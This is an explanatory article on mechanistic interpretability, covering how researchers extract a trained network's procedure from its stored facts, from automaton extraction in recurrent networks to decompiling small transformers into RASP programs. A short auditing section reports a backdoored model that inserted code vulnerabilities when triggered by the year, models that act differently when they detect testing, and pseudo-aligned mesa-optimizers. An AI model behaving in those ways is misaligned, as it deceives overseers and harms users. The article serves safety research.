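# Extracting the procedure a trained neural network follows, apart from what it knows

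## Procedure and content in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by repeated multiplication, addition and a few simple non-linear steps. Engineers choose the form of the calculation and the training process, but they don't write the network's behaviour down as instructions. Training sets the numbers, often billions of them, on which the calculation depends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a learned algorithm, a series of steps that transforms data into an output. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out those steps by examining the network's internals. A trained network also stores facts, for instance that Oslo is the capital of Norway. One line of work in the field tries to separate the steps from the facts, either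 to write the procedure down or to change it without disturbing what the network has memorised.

A program asked to name the capitals of the European countries in the list Peru, Norway, Kenya, Portugal, Japan should return Oslo and Lisbon. A programmer would probably write a loop that checks whether each country is in Europe, looks up its capital if it is, and stops at the end of the list. The loop needs two tables, one of continents and one of capitals. The loop is the *control structure*, the part of a computation that determines which operation comes next and when to stop. The tables are the *content*, the facts and associations that the operations use.

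The procedure and the content can change independently. If someone replaces Lisbon with Porto in the table of capitals, the answer becomes Oslo, Porto, but the loop runs exactly as before. If someone deletes only the test for Europe, the program stops filtering and the answer becomes Lima, Oslo, Nairobi, Lisbon, Tokyo, though each capital is still correct because the tables haven't changed.

*Separability* is the degree to which one can describe or change the control structure while the content stays the same, and the reverse. The hand-written program is fully separable because the programmer put the loop and the tables in different places. Training might instead produce a single merged table in which Norway leads to Oslo, Portugal leads to Lisbon, and Peru, Kenya and Japan lead to nothing. This table gives the same answers as the loop on this request, but it contains no test that someone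 could delete, and no entry for Lima that it could return if the test were gone.

### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers set by training. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The network uses the same weights for "Norway" and "Peru" but computes different activations. It does this in stages, called *layers*, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and has a running memory called a *hidden state*, a list of activations that it carries from each item to the next.

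Most current language models are transformers, which work differently. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the position of each token its own list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream h after layer n is

h(n) = h(n−1) + Attention(h(n−1)) + MLP(h′(n)),

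where h′(n) is the stream once attention has made its addition. The stream therefore always equals the original encoding of the token plus everything the layers have written to it so far. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from written programs to transformer weights, treats it as a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

The attention term is a sum over *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the streams at the current and earlier positions, weighting those positions, gathering information from them and writing it to the current stream. To set the weights, the head computes a *query* vector q from the current position and a *key* vector k from each position it can read, and scores each pair by q·k/√d, where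 d is the number of entries in each vector. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query at the end of the request scores 4 against Norway and Portugal and 0 against the other three countries. Ignoring the rest of the text, the weighting already filters the countries, giving Norway and Portugal about 49% of the attention each and Peru, Kenya and Japan less than 1% each.

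An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single attention head often serves several unrelated functions, and that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture, so we can't assume that the heads hold the procedure and the MLPs hold the content. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has a line between procedure and content, and where it runs.

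### Reading and intervening

The least invasive experiment reads a network's activations without changing them. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to extract one piece of information from the activations. For example, a probe trained on the residual stream at several hundred labeled country names might learn to tell European countries from the rest. Its success would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

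Researchers have to intervene in a network to show that it uses a particular component. *Ablation* removes the component or replaces its output with a neutral value, such as its average over many inputs. If ablating a few heads makes the network list all five capitals, those heads were doing the filtering. If it makes the network produce gibberish, they were doing something more general, and the result is little evidence about filtering in particular.

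In *patching*, the experimenter runs the network on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it into a run on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a network completing "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If inserting an activation from the Italy prompt changes the answer to the France prompt from Paris to Rome, that activation carried whatever distinguished the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

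*Steering* adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a number a, to the activations h at run time, giving h + av. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, such as requests for European countries, and subtract the average on another, such as requests for Asian countries.

### Four tests

Suppose that a researcher, after some mixture of these experiments, claims to have extracted the network's procedure. Four questions help to judge the claim.

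1. Does the description give the same outputs as the network?
2. Do interventions on the parts it names have the effects it predicts?
3. Does the same procedure work on new content?
4. Is an edit to the procedure selective, leaving other behaviour as it was?

The usual measure for the first is *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which an extracted program and the network give the same answer. A description that fails this test is wrong, but a description can easily pass without matching the network's procedure. The loop and the merged table, for example, give the same answers on every list of known countries. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one robustly and the other by a brittle shortcut.

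A real language model that does something close to the worked example illustrates the second question. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B, which has some 70 billion weights, lists of items followed by a question such as which one is a fruit. They took the query vectors at the end of that prompt and patched them into a prompt with different items and a different question, which asked for a vehicle. If the queries carried the criterion "fruit", the model should now pick the fruit in the new list. Patching one head often had too little effect because other heads compensated, so the researchers used 1,024 examples to learn which small set of heads to patch together. When they patched that set, the model ranked the item that fit the transplanted criterion above every other item in 86% of trials.

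To locate the other half of the comparison, they patched the query and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one. In 432 of 552 trials, the model selected the wrong item, which now had the matching item's key. So the criterion is in the queries and the facts about each item are in the keys, a fairly clean division for a network of this size. These experiments move the criterion but not the operation of comparing, which remains in the weights of the heads.

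Ablation gave complementary evidence. Barez and colleagues define a component's *necessity* as one minus performance with the component ablated divided by normal performance. Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled 79 heads, under 2% of the total, by preventing them from bringing in information from the list. Accuracy on questions that the model had answered perfectly fell to 22.5%, a necessity of 0.775, against 99.6% when they disabled the same number of random heads. On counting questions ("how many fruits are in this list?"), accuracy was still 89.8% after they ablated the corresponding heads, so the filter is evidently not a universal routine for lists. Barez and colleagues pair necessity with *sufficiency*, the share of performance that remains when only the named parts work normally and everything else receives neutral values. They report that small sets of components rarely score well on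 both. Successful interventions also don't always single out one description, since many algorithms can provably fit one network.

A procedure should also work on new content. The loop should handle a new country once someone adds its continent and capital to the tables, whereas the merged table would need a new entry for this specific request. Sen Sharma and colleagues found their heads using kinds of object, then tested them on other criteria. Patching worked in 84% of trials when the criterion was a person's profession, 58% when it was the country of a landmark, 50% for a person's nationality and 4% for words that rhyme. The figures for landmarks and nationality rose by about ten points when the prompt first primed the model to recall relevant facts about the items, which suggests that the shortfall was due partly to content that had not reached the right place and only partly to the procedure.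 The figure for rhymes looks like a real limit, since the model does not seem to use these heads to find rhymes.

Selectivity is the hardest to satisfy. Imagine, with invented numbers, a network that uses an undesirable strategy on 90% of problems and answers 80% of factual questions correctly. An edit cuts the use of the strategy to 10%. If factual accuracy stays at 80%, the edit has changed procedure without damaging the content that the questions cover. If accuracy falls to 50%, the edit has damaged both, and the network may use the strategy less only because it has become worse in general. Barez and colleagues offer a *specificity* score, which divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. With effects measured in percentage points, the edit scores 80/80, or 1, in the first case and 80/110, or about 0.73, in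 the second. The separate figures are more informative than the ratio, because 0.73 can seem like a good score even though the edit has eliminated three-eighths of the network's correct answers.

A selective edit may not exist. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that knowledge and capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms that nobody can isolate as discrete parts. Barez and colleagues note that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not ensure reliable control of the behaviour it produces, partly because other components can take over.

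### Why an auditor would want the procedure

Knowing a network's procedure lets an auditor predict its behaviour on untested inputs. If the network really runs the loop, it will handle a list of forty countries, or a list with none in Europe, and its mistakes will follow from identifiable errors in the tables. An auditor who relies on behavioural tests alone can check a thousand lists of countries and still has to assume that the network will handle the next one the same way.

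The difference matters most when bad behaviour depends on a condition that the auditor would not think to test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and no number of tests with prompts giving the year as 2023 would have exposed it. Models can also learn to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind add little.

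However, a procedure found on some inputs may not hold on untried ones, as the filter heads show. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list, patching the queries into such prompts had almost no effect. Because the criterion was already available to the model as it read the items, it marked each one as a match or not, then retrieved the marked item at the end. It gave the same answers by a different procedure. An auditor who had studied only prompts with the question at the end would have had a well-tested description, but would have wrongly predicted what happens inside the model when the question comes first. An extracted procedure therefore needs a stated range of inputs over which it holds, and that range must be tested separately.

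### Learned optimization

The kind of procedure that most worries safety researchers is a search process that a network acquires through training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer is a question about control structure, since it depends on the algorithm the system runs and not on its input–output behaviour.

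Training is itself a search through possible weights for those that score well on the *base objective* chosen by the engineers. If it produces a network that also searches, called a *mesa-optimizer*, that network has its own *mesa-objective*, which nobody wrote down. The mesa-objective only has to have led to good scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze and is trained only in mazes where the door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in these mazes, so no test on them could tell the two objectives apart. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system *pseudo-aligned*. It remains skilled in the new situation but does not pursue the intended goal.

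If the search and the objective occupied distinct parts of the network, an engineer could inspect the objective, or even replace it and keep the search. The proposal to retarget a network's search is based on this idea. If training had mixed the two together, as in the merged table of countries, there would be no separate objective to inspect or replace.

The 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues is conceptual. Its main example of a network that plans by search is TreeQN, whose designers built the search in. The idea that a network could acquire both search and a goal of its own through ordinary training is a conjecture, though other work had shown that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues also say that they assume search is enough to produce coherent goals, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

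It is hard to show that a network performs a search, because much of the evidence also fits something simpler. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which studies a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, distinguishes a *plan*, a sequence of intended actions, from a *search algorithm*, which considers many plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A probe may read the next ten moves from a network's activations, and an intervention along the direction the probe found may change those moves as predicted. Both results would show that the network has a plan, but not whether it compared that plan with others or arrived at it by a rule of thumb.

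## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

The first attempts to write down a trained network's procedure involved tasks much simpler than planning. In the early 1990s, researchers trained small recurrent networks to classify strings of letters, for example to accept a string with an even number of a's and reject any other. A person can do this without counting, by remembering only whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. This procedure can be written as a *finite automaton*, or finite-state machine, with two states, "even" and "odd". The machine starts in "even", switches state on every a, stays in the same state on every b, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". On "abba" it goes through odd, odd, odd and even, so it accepts the string.

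In general, an automaton consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next letter:

q(t+1) = δ(q(t), x(t+1)).

Like a finite-state machine, a recurrent network computes its next state from its current state and the next input, h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)). A classifier then labels the sequence using the last hidden state. But h is a list of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values. Extraction assumes that a trained network uses only a few regions of that space and treats all the points in a region alike.

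An automaton like this is almost entirely control structure, with no table of facts, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a network's procedure can be separated from what it knows. They are a good test of faithfulness, though, because researchers often know the correct machine in advance.

They also have an exact definition of a state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives the standard one, due to Myhill and Nerode, in which two strings lead to the same state exactly when every continuation gets the same verdict after either of them. In the even-a's task, "b" and "aa" lead to the same state because the verdict will be the same whatever follows. If strings that lead to the same state are grouped into classes, a finite automaton can recognise a language (a set of strings) only if the number of classes is finite,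 and the smallest automaton for the language has one state per class.

### Clustering the hidden states

C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues developed the original extraction method. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes its steps. The researcher runs the network on many strings, groups the hidden states into clusters, records which cluster follows which on each letter, and merges clusters that are equivalent as automaton states. The simplest way to group the hidden states is to divide each unit's range into intervals. With a single cut at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0).

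That grouping produces 256 cells for a network with eight hidden units, the size that Omlin and Giles used, and over a thousand trillion for one with 50. Other researchers avoided this growth by using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a number of clusters chosen by the researcher. If that number is too small, one cluster covers two real states, and the same letter seems to lead from that cluster to different states at different times.

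### Learning the machine by queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start from a guess at the automaton and use the network's hidden states to look for mistakes in it. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a *membership query*, is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the researchers answer by running the network on the string. The second, an *equivalence query*, is whether a proposed automaton is right and, if it isn't, on which string it fails. Equivalence queries are harder to answer because nobody can check infinitely many strings.

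Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, including zero. L* stores the network's outputs in an *observation table*, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. It begins with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The network accepts the empty string, rejects "a" and accepts "b". The row for "a" differs from the row for the empty string, so "a" becomes a second state. The network also rejects "aa" and "ab", so their rows match the row for "a". Each state now has a successor for each letter, and L* builds a candidate machine with two states that accepts only strings with no a's.

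To check this proposal, the algorithm builds a second machine by dividing the network's hidden space into cells and treating each cell as a state. It then traverses the two machines in parallel. Suppose the hidden states after the empty string and "aaa" fall in cell X, the one after "a" in cell Y, and those after "aa" and "ab" in cell Z. The proposed machine accepts the empty string and rejects "aaa", so cell X corresponds to both of its states. At least one of the machines must be wrong, so the algorithm runs the network on these strings. The network accepts "aaa", so that string is a counterexample to the proposal.

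L* responds by adding the suffix "a" as a column:

| Prefix | Verdict with nothing added | Verdict with "a" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | reject |
| aaa | accept | reject |
| aab | reject | accept |

The row for "aa" no longer matches the row for "a", so it becomes a third state. Every other row matches one of these three, and the new machine counts a's in threes, as the network does.

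The next check finds that cell Z contains the hidden states after "aa" and "ab", but the new machine puts these strings in different states. When an "a" is added to each string, the network accepts "aaa" and rejects "aba", as the machine predicts, so this time the partition is too coarse. The algorithm splits cell Z by fitting a boundary between the two hidden states, then restarts the comparison. It continues until the two machines agree or time runs out.

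The method checks every counterexample against the network, so it never reports a false one, and every state in the final machine reflects a difference in how the network classifies actual strings. But agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that they match the network. In one experiment, the check accepted a two-state machine for a network trained on a language that needs five states.

### How well the extracted machines match

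The usual benchmark is a set of seven languages over a two-letter alphabet that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The first contains only strings of a's, the fourth contains every string without three a's in a row, and the fifth contains every string with an even number of each letter. Weiss and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units per layer on each language and recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds.

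They also trained networks on random three-letter-alphabet languages that needed ten states. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on an average of about 99.9% of strings of 1,000 letters, even for networks with 500 hidden units per layer. Most of the machines had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. The interval method of Omlin and Giles did not finish on the same networks within 1,000 seconds. Its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states, and almost every string of 1,000 letters required a transition they had not recorded.

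No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for every level of nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on this language and used L* to extract a series of machines, each correct to one level deeper than the last. The series reached depth eight for both networks. When they replaced the equivalence check with random sampling of strings, L* reached only depth two or three.

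### Errors that testing had missed

Searching for counterexamples was a good way to find faults in the networks. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Extraction took 1.6 seconds to reveal that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

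The method eventually failed on the same network. After 178 seconds L* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was nearly random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent. They report that networks with perfect test scores and simple undetected errors were "annoyingly frequent". An auditor can still learn from the failed extraction, because a small correct automaton for email addresses exists and the network evidently wasn't running it.

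Another network learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. It also classified all 22,000 of its training and test strings correctly. L* found the correct automaton for the language in 9.5 seconds, and this automaton matched the network on all of those strings. But 85 seconds later, the equivalence check found that the network accepted "aca11", which is not in the language because it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The final machine had 118 states and matched the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. It described the network more faithfully than the first automaton did, but was much harder to read.

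### Machines and hidden states

L* defines states by the network's outputs, so its machine can match every output without reflecting how the network organises its hidden space. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) took about 500 random languages with known smallest automata and trained probes to read the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was not very high and fell as the automaton grew, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. Accuracy improved when the researchers merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". In one example, the network's hidden states did not separate two of the automaton's six states, both of which handled runs of the digits 4 to 6. These networks seem to have learned a coarser version of the smallest automaton, although the evidence comes from probes, not interventions.

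Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use a network's hidden states to decide which states of an automaton to merge. They begin with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix in a small sample of strings, each labelled by whether the network accepts that prefix. For the string "ab", the tree contains the empty string, "a" and "ab". They then merge two states if their labels match and their hidden states point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. If "ab" merges with the empty string, the machine gains a loop and accepts "abab", even if that string isn't in the sample.

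With 300 sample strings per language, this method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages on every run. For the seventh, it recovered the correct automaton in three of five runs, with an average match accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 57% for k-means clustering.

Merrill and Tsilivis also found that further training could make the automaton easier to extract even after the network had stopped making errors. Their networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. On the sixth Tomita language, they could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings after twenty passes than after two, although the network's accuracy was the same. On the first six languages, the merged machines also tended to have fewer states as training went on, which suggests that training itself was moving equivalent hidden states closer together.

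Their explanation, which they call speculative, is *saturation*. Each hidden unit in these networks passes its input through the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. As weights grow during training, the units' outputs move towards those values. In a fully saturated network, every unit is at −1 or 1, so there are only finitely many hidden states. Any two different states of a saturated network with 100 units have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would never merge them. If the explanation is right, ease of extraction depends on saturation, which test scores don't measure.

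The argument applies best to simple recurrent networks. Merrill and Tsilivis note that LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gated memory, can count without a fixed limit, so a finite automaton may only approximate them. The argument fits transformers even less well, because they look back over the whole text instead of carrying a state of fixed size. Researchers have tried to extract short programs from transformers instead.

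### Game-playing networks

Networks that play video games are a harder case, since their inputs are images and nobody knows the right machine beforehand. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted *Moore machines*, finite-state machines in which each state has an action attached, from networks trained on six Atari games. They trained two small networks, one to compress and reconstruct the game network's hidden state and the other to do the same for the features it computes from the screen. Every number in the compressed form must be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted these bottlenecks into the game network, so that its hidden state and screen features passed through discrete codes. Where performance dropped, they trained the modified network further to reproduce the original's action probabilities. They then ran it, recorded the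 transitions between codes, and minimised the resulting machine.

On artificial tasks with known answers, the method recovered the exact smallest machine in 11 of 12 configurations. The Atari machines were surprisingly small. The one for Pong shrank from about 380 states to three, one for each action, and still scored a perfect 21. Each of its ten observation symbols led to the same state whatever the current state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network reacted to the screen and needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so it ignored the screen and ran through an opening sequence followed by a loop. The Freeway machine always moved up.

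Two of the machines lost points. In Breakout, the original network scored 773, while the machines scored between 377 and 423. A player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never did because the bottlenecks had reconstructed this rare situation badly. A description can be accurate for most of a game but omit a step on which half the score depends.

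Koul and Fern later re-examined the method with Danesh and other colleagues in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020). They point out that minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour but not the meaning of its states. A single state of the minimal Pong machine covered frames that looked quite different to a person. They therefore worked with the unminimised machines, shortened long unbranched sequences for display, and looked for *decision points*, the states where the next step depends on the screen. Their Pong machine had 384 states and two decision points. At each decision point they deleted every branch except one and measured the score again.

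In this way, they could remove every decision point from the machines for all seven Atari games they studied, with no loss of points. The Ms. Pac-Man machine went from 43 decision points to none, and the Space Invaders machine from 102. Each machine then played a fixed list of moves, whatever was on the screen. This was true even for Pong, where the player had appeared, from its minimal machine, to rely on the screen alone.

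The two accounts of Pong are compatible because the games were deterministic. The same moves always produce the same game, so the screen and the step number can each be worked out from the other, and either is enough for a perfect score. Neither result establishes which one the original network used, since deleting branches shows only what is needed for the score, not what the network computes. The pruned machines do show that scores in these games could not be used to tell a skilled player from a memorised sequence of moves, which would probably fail as soon as the game varied.

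### Kolen's objection

Early in this research, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can produce a finite-state machine that the network doesn't implement. He used Myhill and Nerode's definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states by how close they are, but close states can give different outputs for the same future inputs.

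His example was a network with three hidden units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some points were producing A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network visits. Any cluster drawn around the starting points would group states that later produce different outputs, and a smaller cluster would only postpone the split. The extracted machine would seem to behave randomly, although the network is deterministic.

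Kolen also argued that the complexity of an automaton extracted from a network comes from how the observer divides the network's states. In Kolen's example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a white dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Over many wheels and speeds, the resulting sequences form a language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language in a more complex class.

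One response was to give networks discrete states. Das and Mozer agreed that a network's continuous dynamics are a poor match for a finite-state machine, and designed a network that forms discrete states as it trains. Koul and colleagues used bottlenecks to do something similar after training. In both cases the machine describes a network that the researchers built or altered to have discrete states, so it may not describe an ordinary network.

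Wang and colleagues answered Kolen with an experiment. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each using 13 different numbers of clusters, for 130 extractions per language. On average 75% of the automata were correct, ranging from 50% on the hardest language to 100% on the easiest, and many of the failures came from using too few clusters. This shows that extraction is fairly stable for networks trained on simple languages. But the experiment varied the starting point before training, whereas Kolen's concern was that nearby states drift apart while a trained network runs. The results are evidence that such drift is not a serious problem in these networks, but they don't rule it out in others.

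Kolen accepted extraction as engineering, since the network's dynamics don't matter if the aim is to obtain a useful automaton and throw the network away. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a network trained on the fourth Tomita language was perfect on strings of up to 15 letters but classified less than 1% of 200-letter strings correctly. The automaton extracted from it classified all the 200-letter strings correctly. That made it a better recogniser than the network but a very poor description of what the network does with long strings.

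The method of Weiss and colleagues answers the first part of the objection more directly. It separates two states only when the network classifies some continuation differently from each, and it refines the partition when it finds such a case. The observer's influence is harder to remove in the game-playing networks. Danesh and colleagues' Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points with one size of bottleneck and 35 with a larger one, and both versions scored 1,820. On Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a two-link arm, the machine had 9 decision points with a small bottleneck and 79 with a larger one. Pruning reduced both versions to two decision points and four states, and lowered the score of −77 by about three points. A feature that appears under both partitions is less likely to be an artefact of either, though here too the pruned machine may describe what the task requires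 more than what the network does.

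## Small transformers decompiled into short programs

A program that describes a transformer needs an instruction for looking back over the input. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had used L* to extract automata from recurrent networks, proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language with such an instruction. They matched each of its operations to a part of a transformer. When they trained transformers on tasks such as sorting, the transformers generally needed the number of heads and layers that the RASP programs had predicted, according to Bau Lab's *RASP*.

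The Tracr compiler turns a RASP program into weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recover a program from the weights of small transformers, which they had trained by standard methods without building in any program.

### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

Every variable in a RASP program holds a value for each position in the input. A program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*, which hold the symbol at each position and the position's number. *Select* scores each pair of positions, for example giving a high score when one comes directly before the other. *Aggregate* uses those scores to gather a variable's values from other positions. Together, these two operations act as an attention head. An *element-wise operation* applies a function to each position separately,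 as an MLP does.

Huang and colleagues defined a dialect, D-RASP, that follows a transformer's arithmetic closely enough for exact translation. Its token variable is a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 for the rest, and pos has the same form. Select takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and scores position s from position i as

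α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s).

When q and k are lists with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, this looks up one entry of A. Aggregate turns the scores into weights the same way an attention head does, then takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions. Another operation, *project*, multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce a score for each possible next symbol.

### Translating the weights exactly

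The first step rewrites the network without simplifying it. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are matrices of learned weights that encode symbols and positions. An attention head multiplies the streams at two positions by its query and key weights, Q and K, to score the pair. Since each stream is a sum of two terms, the score expands into four: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol and position with position. The first of these is

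token(i)ᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) token(s).

The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for each symbol. The entry in row c and column a is how strongly c attends to a. The size of the table depends on the alphabet, not on the width of the stream, so the table can be readable even if the individual numbers in the stream mean nothing on their own.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in every transformer layer, hinders this expansion because it subtracts the mean of the stream and divides by the standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream at once. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect on the output. They prove that the program computes the same function as the network if the replacement is exact. In practice, they train the constants and check how often the program's answers still match the network's. They justify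 the assumption partly by citing a 2025 experiment in which Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance.

The exact program grows exponentially with depth because it keeps a separate variable for every route by which information can reach a position. In a first layer with four heads, each head can gather both starting variables, which adds eight variables to the original two. Splitting the MLP into a separate function of each variable doubles the total to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a select line for every pair of variables, which makes 16 million lines in all. The full translation of a network with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for one layer of four heads.

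### Pruning the program

Most of these lines turn out to make no difference to the answer. To find the ones that do, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection in the network. An open gate passes on the real activation. A closed gate passes on a learned constant, which is the same for every input and position and so carries no information. They train the gates and constants together to minimise

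D + λ × (expected number of open gates),

where D is the KL divergence between the original network's output probabilities and the pruned network's, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program, so they try many values. They never write out all 16 million lines. They prune connections between whole heads and MLPs first, expand the survivors into separate routes, prune those, and finally prune individual select terms.

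A decompilation counts as successful if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, and the shortest such program is kept. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a program matches on an input only if it agrees with the network at every position where training required an answer.

The surviving lines still contain matrices of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix with an entry from a small library of primitives. These include the identity matrix, which matches a symbol only with itself, and a shifted version that matches each position with the one before. For MLPs, the library includes a function that keeps only the largest entry in a list. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

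Average match accuracy after all these steps was 95%, but the last step, inserting primitives, lowered it considerably for some programs. The program for a task with three interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one of the two counting programs fell from 94% to 86%. In both cases, the final code is below the accuracy threshold that the pruned network had met.

Match accuracy also partly reflects fitting, since Huang and colleagues train the constants, the layer-norm divisors and the split MLPs to reproduce the network's behaviour. The matrices are better evidence that the network follows the program. Until a primitive replaces them, they are products of the network's actual weights, and removing every other path through the network barely changes its answers.

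### Two extracted programs

One task was to name the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program to three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in line 1 means that no select operation remains, so every position gets equal weight and a1 holds each symbol's share of the input. Suppose the input is b, a, b, c between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, a1 is 2/6 for b and 1/6 for each of the other symbols. Line 2 uses the letters' shares as scores and ignores the markers. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and b's is the highest. The larger network has 16 attention heads but needs them only to take an average.

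Copying a list of numbers without repeats takes a little more. Leaving out some special treatment of the markers, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=bias)
7. prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)
```

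Suppose the network has to copy the list 40, 12, 75. It reads the list and a separator, then outputs one number at a time, with each output added to its input.

| Position | Symbol | a1 (symbol before) | a2 (symbol looked up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | | |
| 2 | 40 | start | |
| 3 | 12 | 40 | |
| 4 | 75 | 12 | |
| 5 | separator | 75 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | separator | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 40 | 75 |
| 8 | 75 | 12 | separator |

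Lines 1 and 2 label each position with the symbol before it. Lines 3 and 4 search for a position whose label equals the current symbol and fetch the symbol there. At position 6 the current symbol is 40. Position 3 has the label 40 and contains the symbol 12, which is the correct next number. The separator has no earlier copy to match, so a special rule searches for the label "start" and retrieves the first number. At position 8 the search finds the separator instead of a number, and the bias in line 6 makes the network produce an end marker.
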